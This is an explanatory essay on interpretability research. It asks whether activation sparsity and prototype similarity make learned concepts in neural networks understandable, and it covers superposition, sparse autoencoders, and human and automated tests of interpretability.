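# Do sparsity and similarity to training examples make learned concepts interpretable?

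## What is a learned concept, and why might a simple property make it interpretable?

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training instead of from written rules. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs are good enough. Nobody decides what the network's internal parts should represent, yet an image network trained only to name the objects in photographs ends up with parts that respond to edges, curves, floppy ears and wheels. Interpretability researchers try to find out what such parts represent and how the network's outputs depend on them.

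Many researchers want networks to learn understandable parts from the start. Since nobody can inspect every part by hand, they impose a simple, measurable property during training and hope it makes the parts understandable. Two popular properties are having few parts active at once and having each part resemble a training example. It has been hard to settle whether either one works.

### Activations, units and directions

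A neural network processes an input in layers of neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responds to the input. Working out what these activations mean is hard, even though researchers can easily access them. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input.

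We can interpret combinations of neurons as well as single neurons. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers on any input, which we can treat as a point in a 512-dimensional space called the activation space. A direction in that space gives each neuron a fixed weight, such as 7 for neuron 12, 2 for neuron 40, and -3 for neuron 300. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, the direction's activation. A single neuron is the special case where only that neuron has a nonzero weight. We use "unit" for anything that yields such a number, including a neuron, a direction, or a channel (in an image network, one detector that runs at every position in the picture). *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argued that networks are fundamentally made of directions.

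A concept here is something that a network represents internally and that one could in principle describe to a person, such as "striped" or "legal language". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any distinct, reusable piece of information, whether or not human words fit it, and treats only some concepts as understandable. The broader definition is worth keeping in mind, because networks may well compute with things we have no words for.

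Still, unfamiliar concepts can be easy to describe. In InceptionV1, an image network, Olah and colleagues found units that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. Nobody had thought to look for these "high-low frequency detectors", and they puzzled the researchers at first. The units seem to help find the edges of objects when the background is out of focus.

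### Why one neuron responds to several things

Some neurons come close to standing for one concept, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether it was detecting something subtle that cats and cars share, and found that it was not. It responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. Such neurons make it hard to trace a computation, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

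Why does this happen? There are at least three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The mildest is a bad choice of axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of two neurons that stores two features, one on each neuron. (In this literature, a "feature" is usually a property that a network represents.) If the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, feature A adds about 0.7 to both neurons, while feature B adds 0.7 to one and subtracts 0.7 from the other. Both neurons then respond to both features and look muddled, but no information is lost. Reading along the rotated directions recovers each feature without interference from the other.

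Crowding is a more serious problem. A network may have more features to store than neurons, so features have to share neurons. This is called superposition. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as the likely source of polysemantic neurons, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies it in small networks built for the purpose. The smallest example has one neuron and two features. Feature A pushes the neuron to +1 and feature B pushes it to −1, so the sign shows which feature is present unless both are present and cancel to zero. If each feature is present on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, they cancel on only one input in ten thousand, so one neuron can store both features with few errors. In the paper's toy networks, clean and polysemantic neurons appear in the same layer, as they do in real networks.

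Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a language model with a single neuron that is either on or off. There are four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model gets A exactly right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. The standard training penalty (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word) then averages ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training rewards better predictions, so here it favors the neuron with two meanings over the neuron with one.

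### Where concepts turn up

Researchers want concepts because the alternatives explain little. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) illustrates the problem with heat maps of important pixels, using a network that labels a photograph of a red sports car "positive". The map highlights the car but doesn't show whether the network responded to the presence of a car, its color, or its sportiness. We therefore can't predict from the map what the network would do with a red bus.

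*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment with people that supports the same point. Researchers built image classifiers for photographs with a caption printed at the bottom, such as a taxi with the word "cab". One classifier relied on the object and another on the caption, and fifty participants tried to tell which was which. With pixel heat maps, 52% got it right, about what guessing would give. With scores for the concepts, they were almost always right. However, the researchers had supplied those concepts by hand, so the result does not extend to concepts that a network learns on its own.

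Concepts appear in three main places. The first is networks designed to contain them. The models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) first predict a list of concepts from the input and then compute the answer from that list. For knee X-rays, the list has ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer is a grade for the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who disagrees with a finding can overwrite it, and the model then recomputes the grade. Other models have the same layout but learn their own concepts during training, without labels.

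Another approach extracts concepts from a network after training, without changing the network. Researchers collect examples with and without a concept, such as "striped", and run both sets through the network. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary is the concept's vector. If moving activations slightly in that direction tends to raise the network's score for "zebra", the concept is related to how the network recognises zebras. Researchers can also extract concepts without labels, for instance by clustering the activations and treating each cluster as a candidate concept.

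Researchers now widely use sparse autoencoders on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a large set. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons and focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, or eight per neuron. Training doesn't assign meanings to the latents, so someone has to look at what activates each one and propose a description, and not every latent has a good one. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that if many latents match human concepts and some do not, we need a way to tell which are which.

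### What is wrong with labels?

The direct way to get a network to learn an understandable concept is to train it on labels for that concept. For example, researchers can show it thousands of pictures marked "black wings" or "no black wings", and penalise it whenever the output of one chosen unit doesn't match the label.

The obvious reason to learn concepts rather than label them by hand is the amount of work labelling takes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) lists two standard datasets, one with 11,788 bird photographs and 112 concepts, the other with 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts. At one judgement per picture per concept, that is about 1.3 million judgements for the birds and 360,000 for the knees, and the X-rays need someone with medical training. Even then the labels can be poor. The bird labels were so noisy that *Concept Bottleneck Models* settled them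 by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label, including any whose wings are out of sight.

A deeper limit is that people can only label concepts they have already thought of. Yeh and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that takes a row of random yes/no facts and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. Someone who knows every fact except one can only guess the output, so a list of concepts can be almost complete and still explain nothing. One missing concept rarely matters this much in real networks, but it may be the most important one. Barez and colleagues note that this is especially awkward for safety work, where the most concerning failures are those nobody foresaw.

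A label also doesn't guarantee that the unit means what its name suggests. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a study of the bird dataset, distinguishes a concept score that predicts well from one that depends on the part of the image where a person would look. If the score for "long beak" depends on other parts of the image, a birdwatcher who corrects it after inspecting the beak gives the rest of the model a number that no longer means what it did in training. Whether a label is understandable also depends on the reader. A pathologist wants explanations that use "intraepithelial", a word most patients don't understand.

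Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe the choice between learning concepts with and without labels as a trade-off between control and scale. Labels give control over what the concepts are. Without them, a network can learn any number of concepts with no labelling work, but the concepts have no names and somebody has to interpret them. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) does this by inspecting the images that most strongly activate each concept, and acknowledges that the method does not scale to large numbers of concepts. People therefore still have to do the work, but after training instead of before it. It would help to have some assurance, before anyone inspects the concepts, that they will make sense.

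### Two rules of thumb

We can call a property intrinsic if a computer can calculate it from the network and its data without human judgement.

The first candidate is activation sparsity, which means that most units are at or near zero on any given input. People also describe things by a few features, as when someone helps a friend recognize a stranger at the station by mentioning only a red coat and a cello case. The second candidate is similarity to training examples, often by way of a prototype, which is a learned point in the network's internal space that is tied to a training example or part of one. A doctor uses this kind of similarity when telling a student that a rash looks like the one they saw on Tuesday.

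Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, used both ideas in one model. They wanted to preserve the relevant information in the input, describe each input with "few non-overlapping concepts", and make each concept immediately meaningful to people. Sparsity was meant to limit the overlap. To convey what a concept means, they represented it by its top-activating examples, the few training inputs to which it responds most strongly. This is weaker than using a prototype, because the examples are chosen after the concept is learned and do nothing to make the concept resemble them. The results on handwritten digits look reasonable. One concept seems to track the diagonal strokes in 7s, and another a stylised 2.

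Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured several qualities of their explanations numerically, but they judged whether people would understand the explanations only by inspecting examples. Their assumption that sparse concepts would be understandable was a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

### The question in 2023, and its three parts

Five years later, Marconato and colleagues reviewed models built on these two heuristics and wrote that "the relationship between these properties and interpretability is unclear". They pointed to known cases in which such models had learned concepts that respond to parts of the input with no obvious meaning. In their view, interpretability depends on alignment, a match between the learned concepts and those of a particular person, and neither heuristic involves that person.

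"Unclear" can mean several things here, and evidence that bears on one of them may be silent on the others.

Researchers can test whether a property is associated with human understanding. They measure how sparse each unit in a large collection is, or how closely it resembles a training example, and ask people what the units respond to. If people answer more accurately for sparser units, sparsity is associated with understanding.

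To test whether imposing the property makes units easier to understand, one would have to train networks that differ only in how strongly the training favors the property, and then compare how well people understand their units. An association between the property and interpretability would not show this, because both may result from the simplicity of what a unit detects. For example, a unit that responds to one rare word is both very sparse and very easy to describe, perhaps because it detects something simple. Forcing another unit to be equally sparse could just split its concept into pieces.

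A stricter question is whether the property is necessary or sufficient for interpretability, since a single counterexample refutes either claim. A unit that tracks the overall brightness of a photograph is active on nearly every picture and is easy to understand, so sparsity is not strictly necessary. A sparse unit that nobody can understand would show that sparsity is not sufficient. A property that is neither necessary nor sufficient can still be a useful rule of thumb if it makes interpretability more likely.

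### A concept people understand and a concept the network uses

All of this concerns whether people understand a concept, which is separate from whether the network uses it. In the classifier that relied on the printed caption, we might well find a direction in the activations that tracks yellow cars. Anyone could understand that direction, but it would be the wrong explanation for why the classifier answered "cab", because the classifier relied on the caption. Conversely, a network may rely heavily on the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, even though no single description fits that neuron.

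An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network computes with. Marconato and colleagues call faithfulness and alignment "orthogonal", meaning that a concept can have either one without the other. Bricken and colleagues make a similar distinction. For a set of latents to be useful, they say, we should be able to tell which inputs activate a latent and how changing it affects later layers, and the effects should fit the description of the inputs. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest is that the activations contain some trace of it. A higher one is that altering the feature changes the network's behaviour by the expected route, and the highest is that an account of the feature correctly predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. A good verbal description is not enough to support the higher-level claims, and neither is a high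 score on an automated test in which a language model writes the description and tries to predict when the unit will be active.

Olah and colleagues gathered both kinds of evidence for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They first showed that the images which activate these units most are reliably curves, and that artificial curves in the right orientation also activate them. They then traced the connections forward and found that later units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as one would expect. Finally, they set a curve detector's weights by hand, following their own account of how it works, and the result closely mimicked the original. This was a lot of work for one small family of units, and most concepts that researchers describe as interpretable have been tested much less.

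## How can one measure whether people understand a concept?

Most researchers measure whether people understand what a unit responds to by setting a task that has a right answer. They don't just ask people whether the unit makes sense to them, because people can feel that they understand something when they don't. Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict its response to an input they haven't seen. The unit's human interpretability score is the share of trials in which people predict correctly after seeing examples of its behaviour. The same unit can score high on one task and low on another, so the details of the tasks matter.

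### Finding the intruder

One of the older tasks comes from research on topic models, which are programs that sort the vocabulary of a large collection of documents into themes. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether people found these themes meaningful. They took the five most probable words in a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another, so that it wouldn't stand out just for being rare. They shuffled the six words and asked eight people each to pick the one that didn't belong. Most people pick apple from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but they can only guess when the words are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, and a guess is right about 17% of the time.

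A score below chance can show that people consistently group words differently from the model, rather than guessing. For example, one topic learned from New York Times articles included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder and so missed the real one.

A topic scores well on an intrusion test if people can recognise its theme, whether or not they can name it. The test covers only the sampled words, so a topic can score well with five coherent words at the top and a jumble below. The difficulty also depends on which intruder is chosen. Of the three kinds of model in the study, the one that includes correlations between topics did worst with people. Chang and colleagues suggested that some of its intruders may have come from closely related topics, which would make them harder to spot.

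### Choosing between two images

In a common test for image networks, people choose between two pictures. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used this test on channels of InceptionV1. In the main version, people saw nine images that activated a channel very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the channel strongly. They were right 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

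That figure depends on the examples as well as the channels. Without any examples, people did little better than chance. With synthetic images, which a computer generates to activate the channel as strongly as possible, they scored 82%. In a second experiment, people scored 73% with a single natural image. People who knew about image networks did no better than others.

Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance people could reach, so they drew the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's activation range. The 92% is therefore an upper bound, and it doesn't measure how well people would do on photographs that activate the channel moderately. The task can also overstate how well people understand units with several meanings. If the examples for a unit show both cat faces and car fronts, a person can match a new car to the old cars without knowing why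 the cats are there too. Borowski and colleagues wrote that they were often surprised that people had found the right image.

The choice of wrong answer affects scores as much here as in the intrusion task. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, tested groups of images that networks had formed without labels. People saw ten images from a group and chose which of two new images belonged with them. When the wrong image came from anywhere else in the dataset, average scores ranged from 72% to 100%, mostly above 90%. When it came from the most similar group, they fell to between 55% and 75%. Someone who has learned only that a group contains dogs will pick a dog over a teapot, but may have to guess when both images show dogs.

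A stricter variant tests whether people know which part of an image matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), 323 crowd workers saw two copies of an image, each with a different region covered, and chose the copy in which the covering changed the unit's activation less. Chance is again 50%, but a general sense of which pictures go together is no longer enough to beat it. Zimmermann and co-authors have since run the two-image task on many more units and built an automated version of it, the Machine Interpretability Score.

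### Ratings and descriptions

Ratings are quicker to collect, and they allow partial credit. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had people rate how well a description of a latent fitted a passage of text, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (it describes the words that activate the latent). But a rating has no right answer, and so no meaningful chance level. Random clicking on this scale averages 2.5, and a generous rater may average more than that on poor descriptions. Ratings can also differ from performance. When Borowski and colleagues asked people how intuitive they found the synthetic images, the answers varied widely around a neutral average, even though the same kind of image had helped people choose correctly 82% of the time.

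A more demanding approach has one person describe the concept and another predict from the description alone. Laina and colleagues kept their pairs of new images but replaced the ten examples with a short phrase, so chance stayed at 50%. For categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people scored 99% from examples and 96% from the category's name. Descriptions sometimes worked better than examples: for the groups from one network that matched ImageNet's categories least well, people scored 72% from examples and 84% from descriptions. People may not notice what ten assorted photographs have in common until a phrase like "low quality photo" describes it.

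This test favours concepts that people can describe to others, as an auditor writing a report would need to do. But a low score could mean either that the unit responds to nothing coherent or that the description is bad. The test also penalises concepts that people recognise easily but struggle to describe, such as a friend's handwriting.

### How much can 30 trials tell us?

Suppose people judge one unit in 30 two-way trials and get 24 right. The score is 24/30, or 80%. If the trials are independent, its standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary if we repeated the experiment, is

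√(0.80 × 0.20 / 30) ≈ 0.073,

or about 7 percentage points. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Laina and colleagues used, gives a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 92%. We can be confident that people weren't guessing, since guessing produces 24 or more correct answers less than once in a thousand experiments. We can't say much more about how well they understood the unit.

Suppose people get 21 out of 30 trials right on a second unit, or 70%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.16/30 + 0.21/30), about 11 points, so the gap of 10 points is smaller than the standard error. If people understood both units equally well, and would get 75% right on either in the long run, a gap at least this large would still turn up nearly half the time. We would need about 290 trials on each unit to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 70%.

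The problem gets worse when researchers rank many units. If people understood 100 units equally well, each with a true score of 80%, and each unit were tested with 30 trials, we should expect about four units to score 93% or more and about six to score 67% or less. Someone who compared the top and bottom of that list would be trying to explain differences that were due to chance. Averages over many units are much less affected by chance. Laina and colleagues had 600 answers behind each of their group averages, which gave an interval of 68% to 75% around a score of 72%. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the formula assumes the answers are independent, and answers from the same person or about the same unit usually aren't.

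Scores from different tasks also need correcting for guessing before they can be compared. People who know the answer in 60% of trials and guess in the rest will score, on average, 80% with two options, 68% with five and 67% with six.

### Intruders in a small language model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied the intrusion task to sparse autoencoders. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell inputs that activate it from inputs that don't, without a description of the latent. They trained autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and allowed 32 active latents at a time (an L0 of 32). People judged 56 of the latents.

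Each trial used five short passages. Four activated the latent with similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activated other latents but not this one. Markers surrounded the words that activated the latent in the four passages, and random words in the intruder, so that a lack of markers wouldn't give it away. People found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

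Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, took the same test. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and 1 means they are identical. People mostly scored higher than the model. Paulo and Belrose found this reassuring, because it suggests the model wasn't succeeding through convoluted patterns that people can't see.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a score based on text similarity, which takes much less compute. A small model converts each passage into a list of numbers, and the score measures whether passages that activate the latent are closer to each other than to passages that don't. Its Pearson correlation with the human scores, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, was only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude. Paulo and Belrose suspected that the small model picked up the general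 subject of a passage and missed which words were marked.

The conference version, published the next year (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), covers 105 latents and reports nearly the same results, 64% for people and a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with Claude. The text-similarity score changed more. A larger text-similarity model reached 0.42 without extra training and 0.78 after extra training on passages from about 300 latents of another network. All of those latents had already done well on automated tests, so the improved score partly reflects the standards of those tests.

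The study's main weakness is that its authors were the human judges. They had designed the task and knew how latents tend to behave, so other readers might do worse. Each latent also got only 10 to 20 human trials, so a score of 65% has a standard error of about 12 points. Such noise usually lowers a correlation, so the true agreement between Claude and these judges may be higher than 0.85. Two human judges agreed with each other at a similar level, 0.87 on 40 latents, but with only three to five trials per latent. Claude's correlations with those two judges were 0.86 and 0.69.

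### Putting a model in the person's place

Some autoencoders have millions of latents, far more than people could judge. Automated interpretability scores use a model instead of a person, usually to describe a latent and then predict its activations from the description. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 was given passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. Using only that description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on every token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

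OpenAI released GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, with a score for each. The vast majority scored poorly, and a little over 1,000 reached 0.8. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, so some neurons may have scored low because GPT-4 described them badly.

Paulo and colleagues added cheaper scores and compared them with the human ratings described above, for 81 descriptions and 700 passages.

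| Score | What the scoring model does with the description | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the latent | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on each token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Judges whether a whole passage activates the latent | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Measures whether the description makes the passage easier to predict | 0.34 |
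| Embedding | Measures the similarity between the description and the passage | 0.32 |

Each score misses different mistakes. Suppose a latent responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but is described as "the word stop". The description may score well on fuzzing because it picks out the right word. It will score worse on detection if the test includes passages with "stop" in other contexts. Without such passages, neither score will reveal the mistake.

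The baseline accuracy also depends on the mix of passages. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The model judges 14 short windows of text: two with the latent's strongest activations, two with weaker ones and ten chosen at random. A model that called every window inactive would be right about ten of the 14, or 71%, so an accuracy of 75% on this mix would mean little.

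Some researchers have a model give the rating instead of testing predictions. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads a latent's top-activating passages and scores the latent against a written rubric. This method has the weaknesses of human ratings, and it doesn't test the model's description on new passages.

Checks of automated judges against people have been small but mostly encouraging. For *RouterInterp* (2026), two people and a language model labelled the same examples without seeing each other's answers, and the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders for images, also found that automated scores correlated with human ones. But the automated system was better than people at describing units and predicting their activations, even though it worked from captions instead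 of the images. Paulo and Belrose saw the opposite with an older model. A judge that outperforms people can give a high score to a unit that no person would understand, so we can't assume that a stronger model will agree with people just because a weaker one did.

Metrics not based on human judgement have ranked methods quite differently from tests on people. Chang and colleagues found that the topic model that was generally best at predicting unseen text, then a standard measure of quality, had the topics that made the least sense to people. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) compared three ways of making heat maps. For each method, 62 people saw photographs of faces with only the pixels it rated most important visible, and judged whether the face was happy or angry. People's accuracy gave a clear ranking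 of the three methods. When the image classifier did the same task, no consistent ranking emerged, and the method that was worst for people sometimes came first. This shows that the same test can measure different things in people and machines, although the experiment was about heat maps, and its classifier was never meant to imitate human judgement as today's language-model judges are.

Automated scores can be noisy too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same latents while changing the text collection, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. Together these choices affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation scores on one small language model, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of autoencoder for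 less than 7%. Average scores were fairly steady, but for three of the four scores tested, the ten best latents under one random choice of examples overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing, which had matched human ratings best in the earlier comparison, was unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed.

Even a reliable score of this kind would only show that someone can predict when a unit is active. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that pushed the model towards words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of its inputs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) found that high average scores don't guarantee that a network has learned the concepts.

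### Strong and weak activations

Many of these tests use the inputs that activate a unit most, which are also the easiest to understand. Paulo and Belrose divided each latent's activations into ten equal groups by strength. People found the intruder 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest groups, and 65% of the time overall. For the latents that people understood best, accuracy stayed above 75% even when the activations were weak.

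A test that uses only a latent's strongest activations can hide differences between descriptions of it. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from top-activating examples were concise and good at ruling out passages that didn't activate the latent, but missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions written from examples across the whole range of activations scored better on average, though some were too broad to be useful.

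Weak activations could be harder to interpret because they are fainter versions of the same concept. To test this, Paulo and Belrose ran another intrusion task in which all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different strength group. If a latent stood for a single concept that is either present or absent, strength would carry no information and nobody could find the odd one out except by chance. The language model Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak activation among very strong ones 51% of the time, against 20% by chance. It did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, at finding a strong activation among weak ones. If the passages differed only in how strongly they expressed one concept, the odd one out should be about equally easy to find in both cases, so faintness doesn't fully explain the result. The strongest group contains only a tenth of a latent's activations,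 so a description that fits it perfectly may be wrong about much of the rest.

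## Why should sparse activation make concepts easier to understand?

Researchers have two reasons to expect sparse activation to make concepts easier to understand. First, the things worth representing, such as French text or legal language, are absent from most inputs, so a code with few active units may end up with a separate unit to represent each one. Second, people can only think about a few things at once, and a sparse code gives them fewer active units to read for each input.

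### Four properties called sparsity

Activation sparsity means that only a few of a layer's units are active on each input, such as ten out of 1,000. The average unit in that layer is active on 1% of inputs, but the same ten units could be active every time while the other 990 never respond. Lifetime sparseness, which is how rarely a single unit is active across a dataset, therefore has to be measured separately.

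A network can also have few connections between its units. This limits how many earlier units someone has to inspect to see why a later one is active, but it doesn't limit how many units are active at once. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Kong and co-authors, who split neurons into smaller ones with fewer connections each, without changing the total number of connections. Measures of polysemanticity fell, even when the splits were random.

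Finally, sparsity can mean that an explanation cites few concepts. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) combines this with activation sparsity in one image classifier. One penalty limits how many concepts are active in a picture, and another limits how many can ever count for or against an answer such as "ball pit". In the paper's example, the model recognises a ball pit from the concepts "colorful", "spheres" and "fence".

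### Counting units and adding up activations

L0 is the number of units that are active on an input, usually averaged over many inputs. L1 is the sum of the activations, ignoring minus signs. The two can rank the same pair of codes in opposite orders:

| Code | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 10 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 2 |

L0 matches what people mean by "few units active", but it is hard to train with. Training makes small changes that reduce a penalty, and lowering an activation from 0.5 to 0.4 doesn't change L0. It does reduce L1, so researchers often penalise L1 instead. Finding the best code under a strict limit on L0 is also NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find a fast method that always works.

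### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

A sparse autoencoder turns a vector of activations, x, into latent activations c₁, c₂ and so on. It multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds a learned constant to each result and sets anything negative to zero. It then rebuilds x by multiplying each latent's activation by a learned direction and adding up the results. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained their autoencoders to minimise

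‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …),

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector.

The first term is the reconstruction error. If x is (3, 1) and x̂ is (2.8, 1.1), the error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. The second term is L1 multiplied by α, which sets how strongly the loss penalizes activity. If α is zero, the autoencoder can use every latent on every input without penalty. If α is very large, the loss is lowest when all the latents are off, despite the resulting reconstruction error.

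Doubling the length of a latent's direction and halving its activation gives the same reconstruction at half the penalty, without making the code any sparser. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

The L1 penalty removes weak activations, as intended, but it also shrinks strong ones. Suppose one latent should have activation v, and no other latent is involved. The best value for the training objective is v − α/2, or zero if that is negative. With α at 0.2, an activation of 1 shrinks to 0.9, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero. Many newer autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty. They keep only the k largest latent activations on each input and set the rest to zero, which limits L0 directly.

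### Why the penalty favours some axes over others

The main argument for sparsity already works in two dimensions. Suppose a layer represents French text as (1, 0) and legal language as (0, 1), and each input contains one or the other. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example of two neurons that store two features:

| Input | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
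| Legal language | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

Both sets of axes preserve all the information, so they have the same reconstruction error, but a person would find the original axes much easier to understand.

The rotation raises L0 from 1 to 2, and L1 from 1 to about 1.41, so a penalty on either one favours the original axes. (A standard autoencoder's latents can't be negative, so it would need an extra latent for −0.71, but L0 and L1 would be the same.) A penalty on the sum of squares wouldn't favour either set of axes, because the sum is 1 on both.

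L1 also gives training a gradient to follow. At an angle θ from the original axes, L1 is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is 1.41 at 45 degrees, 1.37 at 30 and 1.16 at 10, so each small turn back towards the original axes lowers the penalty. L0, by contrast, stays at 2 until the axes line up exactly.

### What the argument assumes

The example assumed that French text and legal language never occur together. Suppose instead that a fraction q of the inputs contain both, as French contracts do, and that the layer represents these as (1, 1). On the original axes, the average L1 is 1 + q. On the rotated axes, a French contract becomes (1.41, 0), so L1 is 1.41 on every input. The average L1 is therefore lower on the rotated axes once more than about 41% of inputs contain both. For L0, the threshold is 50%. The argument therefore requires causes that usually occur separately. Even below these thresholds,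 an autoencoder with spare latents may also learn one for a common combination.

Most sentences aren't about tax law, and most photographs don't contain a giraffe. Bricken and colleagues appeal to a long-standing hypothesis that many of the natural causes behind data are sparse in this way. They add that the few features researchers have identified in language models seem to be very sparse, but that we know little about which features exist.

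The argument also assumes that each concept corresponds to one direction. Shi and colleagues discuss language models that represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Some researchers suspect that such circles are made of simpler features. If they aren't, an autoencoder will still produce a sparse code, but each latent will represent only part of a circle.

Even if sparse coding finds the true causes, people may not have names for them. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold. It might learn to detect a chemical structure that matters for folding but that no chemist would recognise at first. Sparse coding is trained to minimise a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, and neither depends on what people know. Rao and colleagues note that sparsity doesn't guarantee that a latent will match a concept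 people can interpret.

### More concepts than neurons

The two-dimensional example had as many units as causes, but under superposition there are more concepts than neurons, so the concepts' directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows how this overlap depends on sparsity, using a small network trained to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds on the error in networks like this, and the bounds are tight when the features are very sparse.

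Overlap causes errors only when features occur together, as with the single neuron that stored two features as +1 and −1. If each feature is present with probability p, Shi and colleagues calculate an expected squared error of 2p² for storing both and p for storing only one. Sharing therefore gives a smaller error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, a fiftyfold difference.

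In a layer with 512 dimensions, at most 512 directions can be at exact right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

An autoencoder that is meant to separate these features needs more latents than the layer has neurons. Infinitely many codes can then reconstruct the same activations exactly, so the choice among them depends on sparsity. Each feature is rarely active, which lets the network fit many features into a layer and also lets researchers use sparsity to separate them.

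### When does sparse coding recover the true causes?

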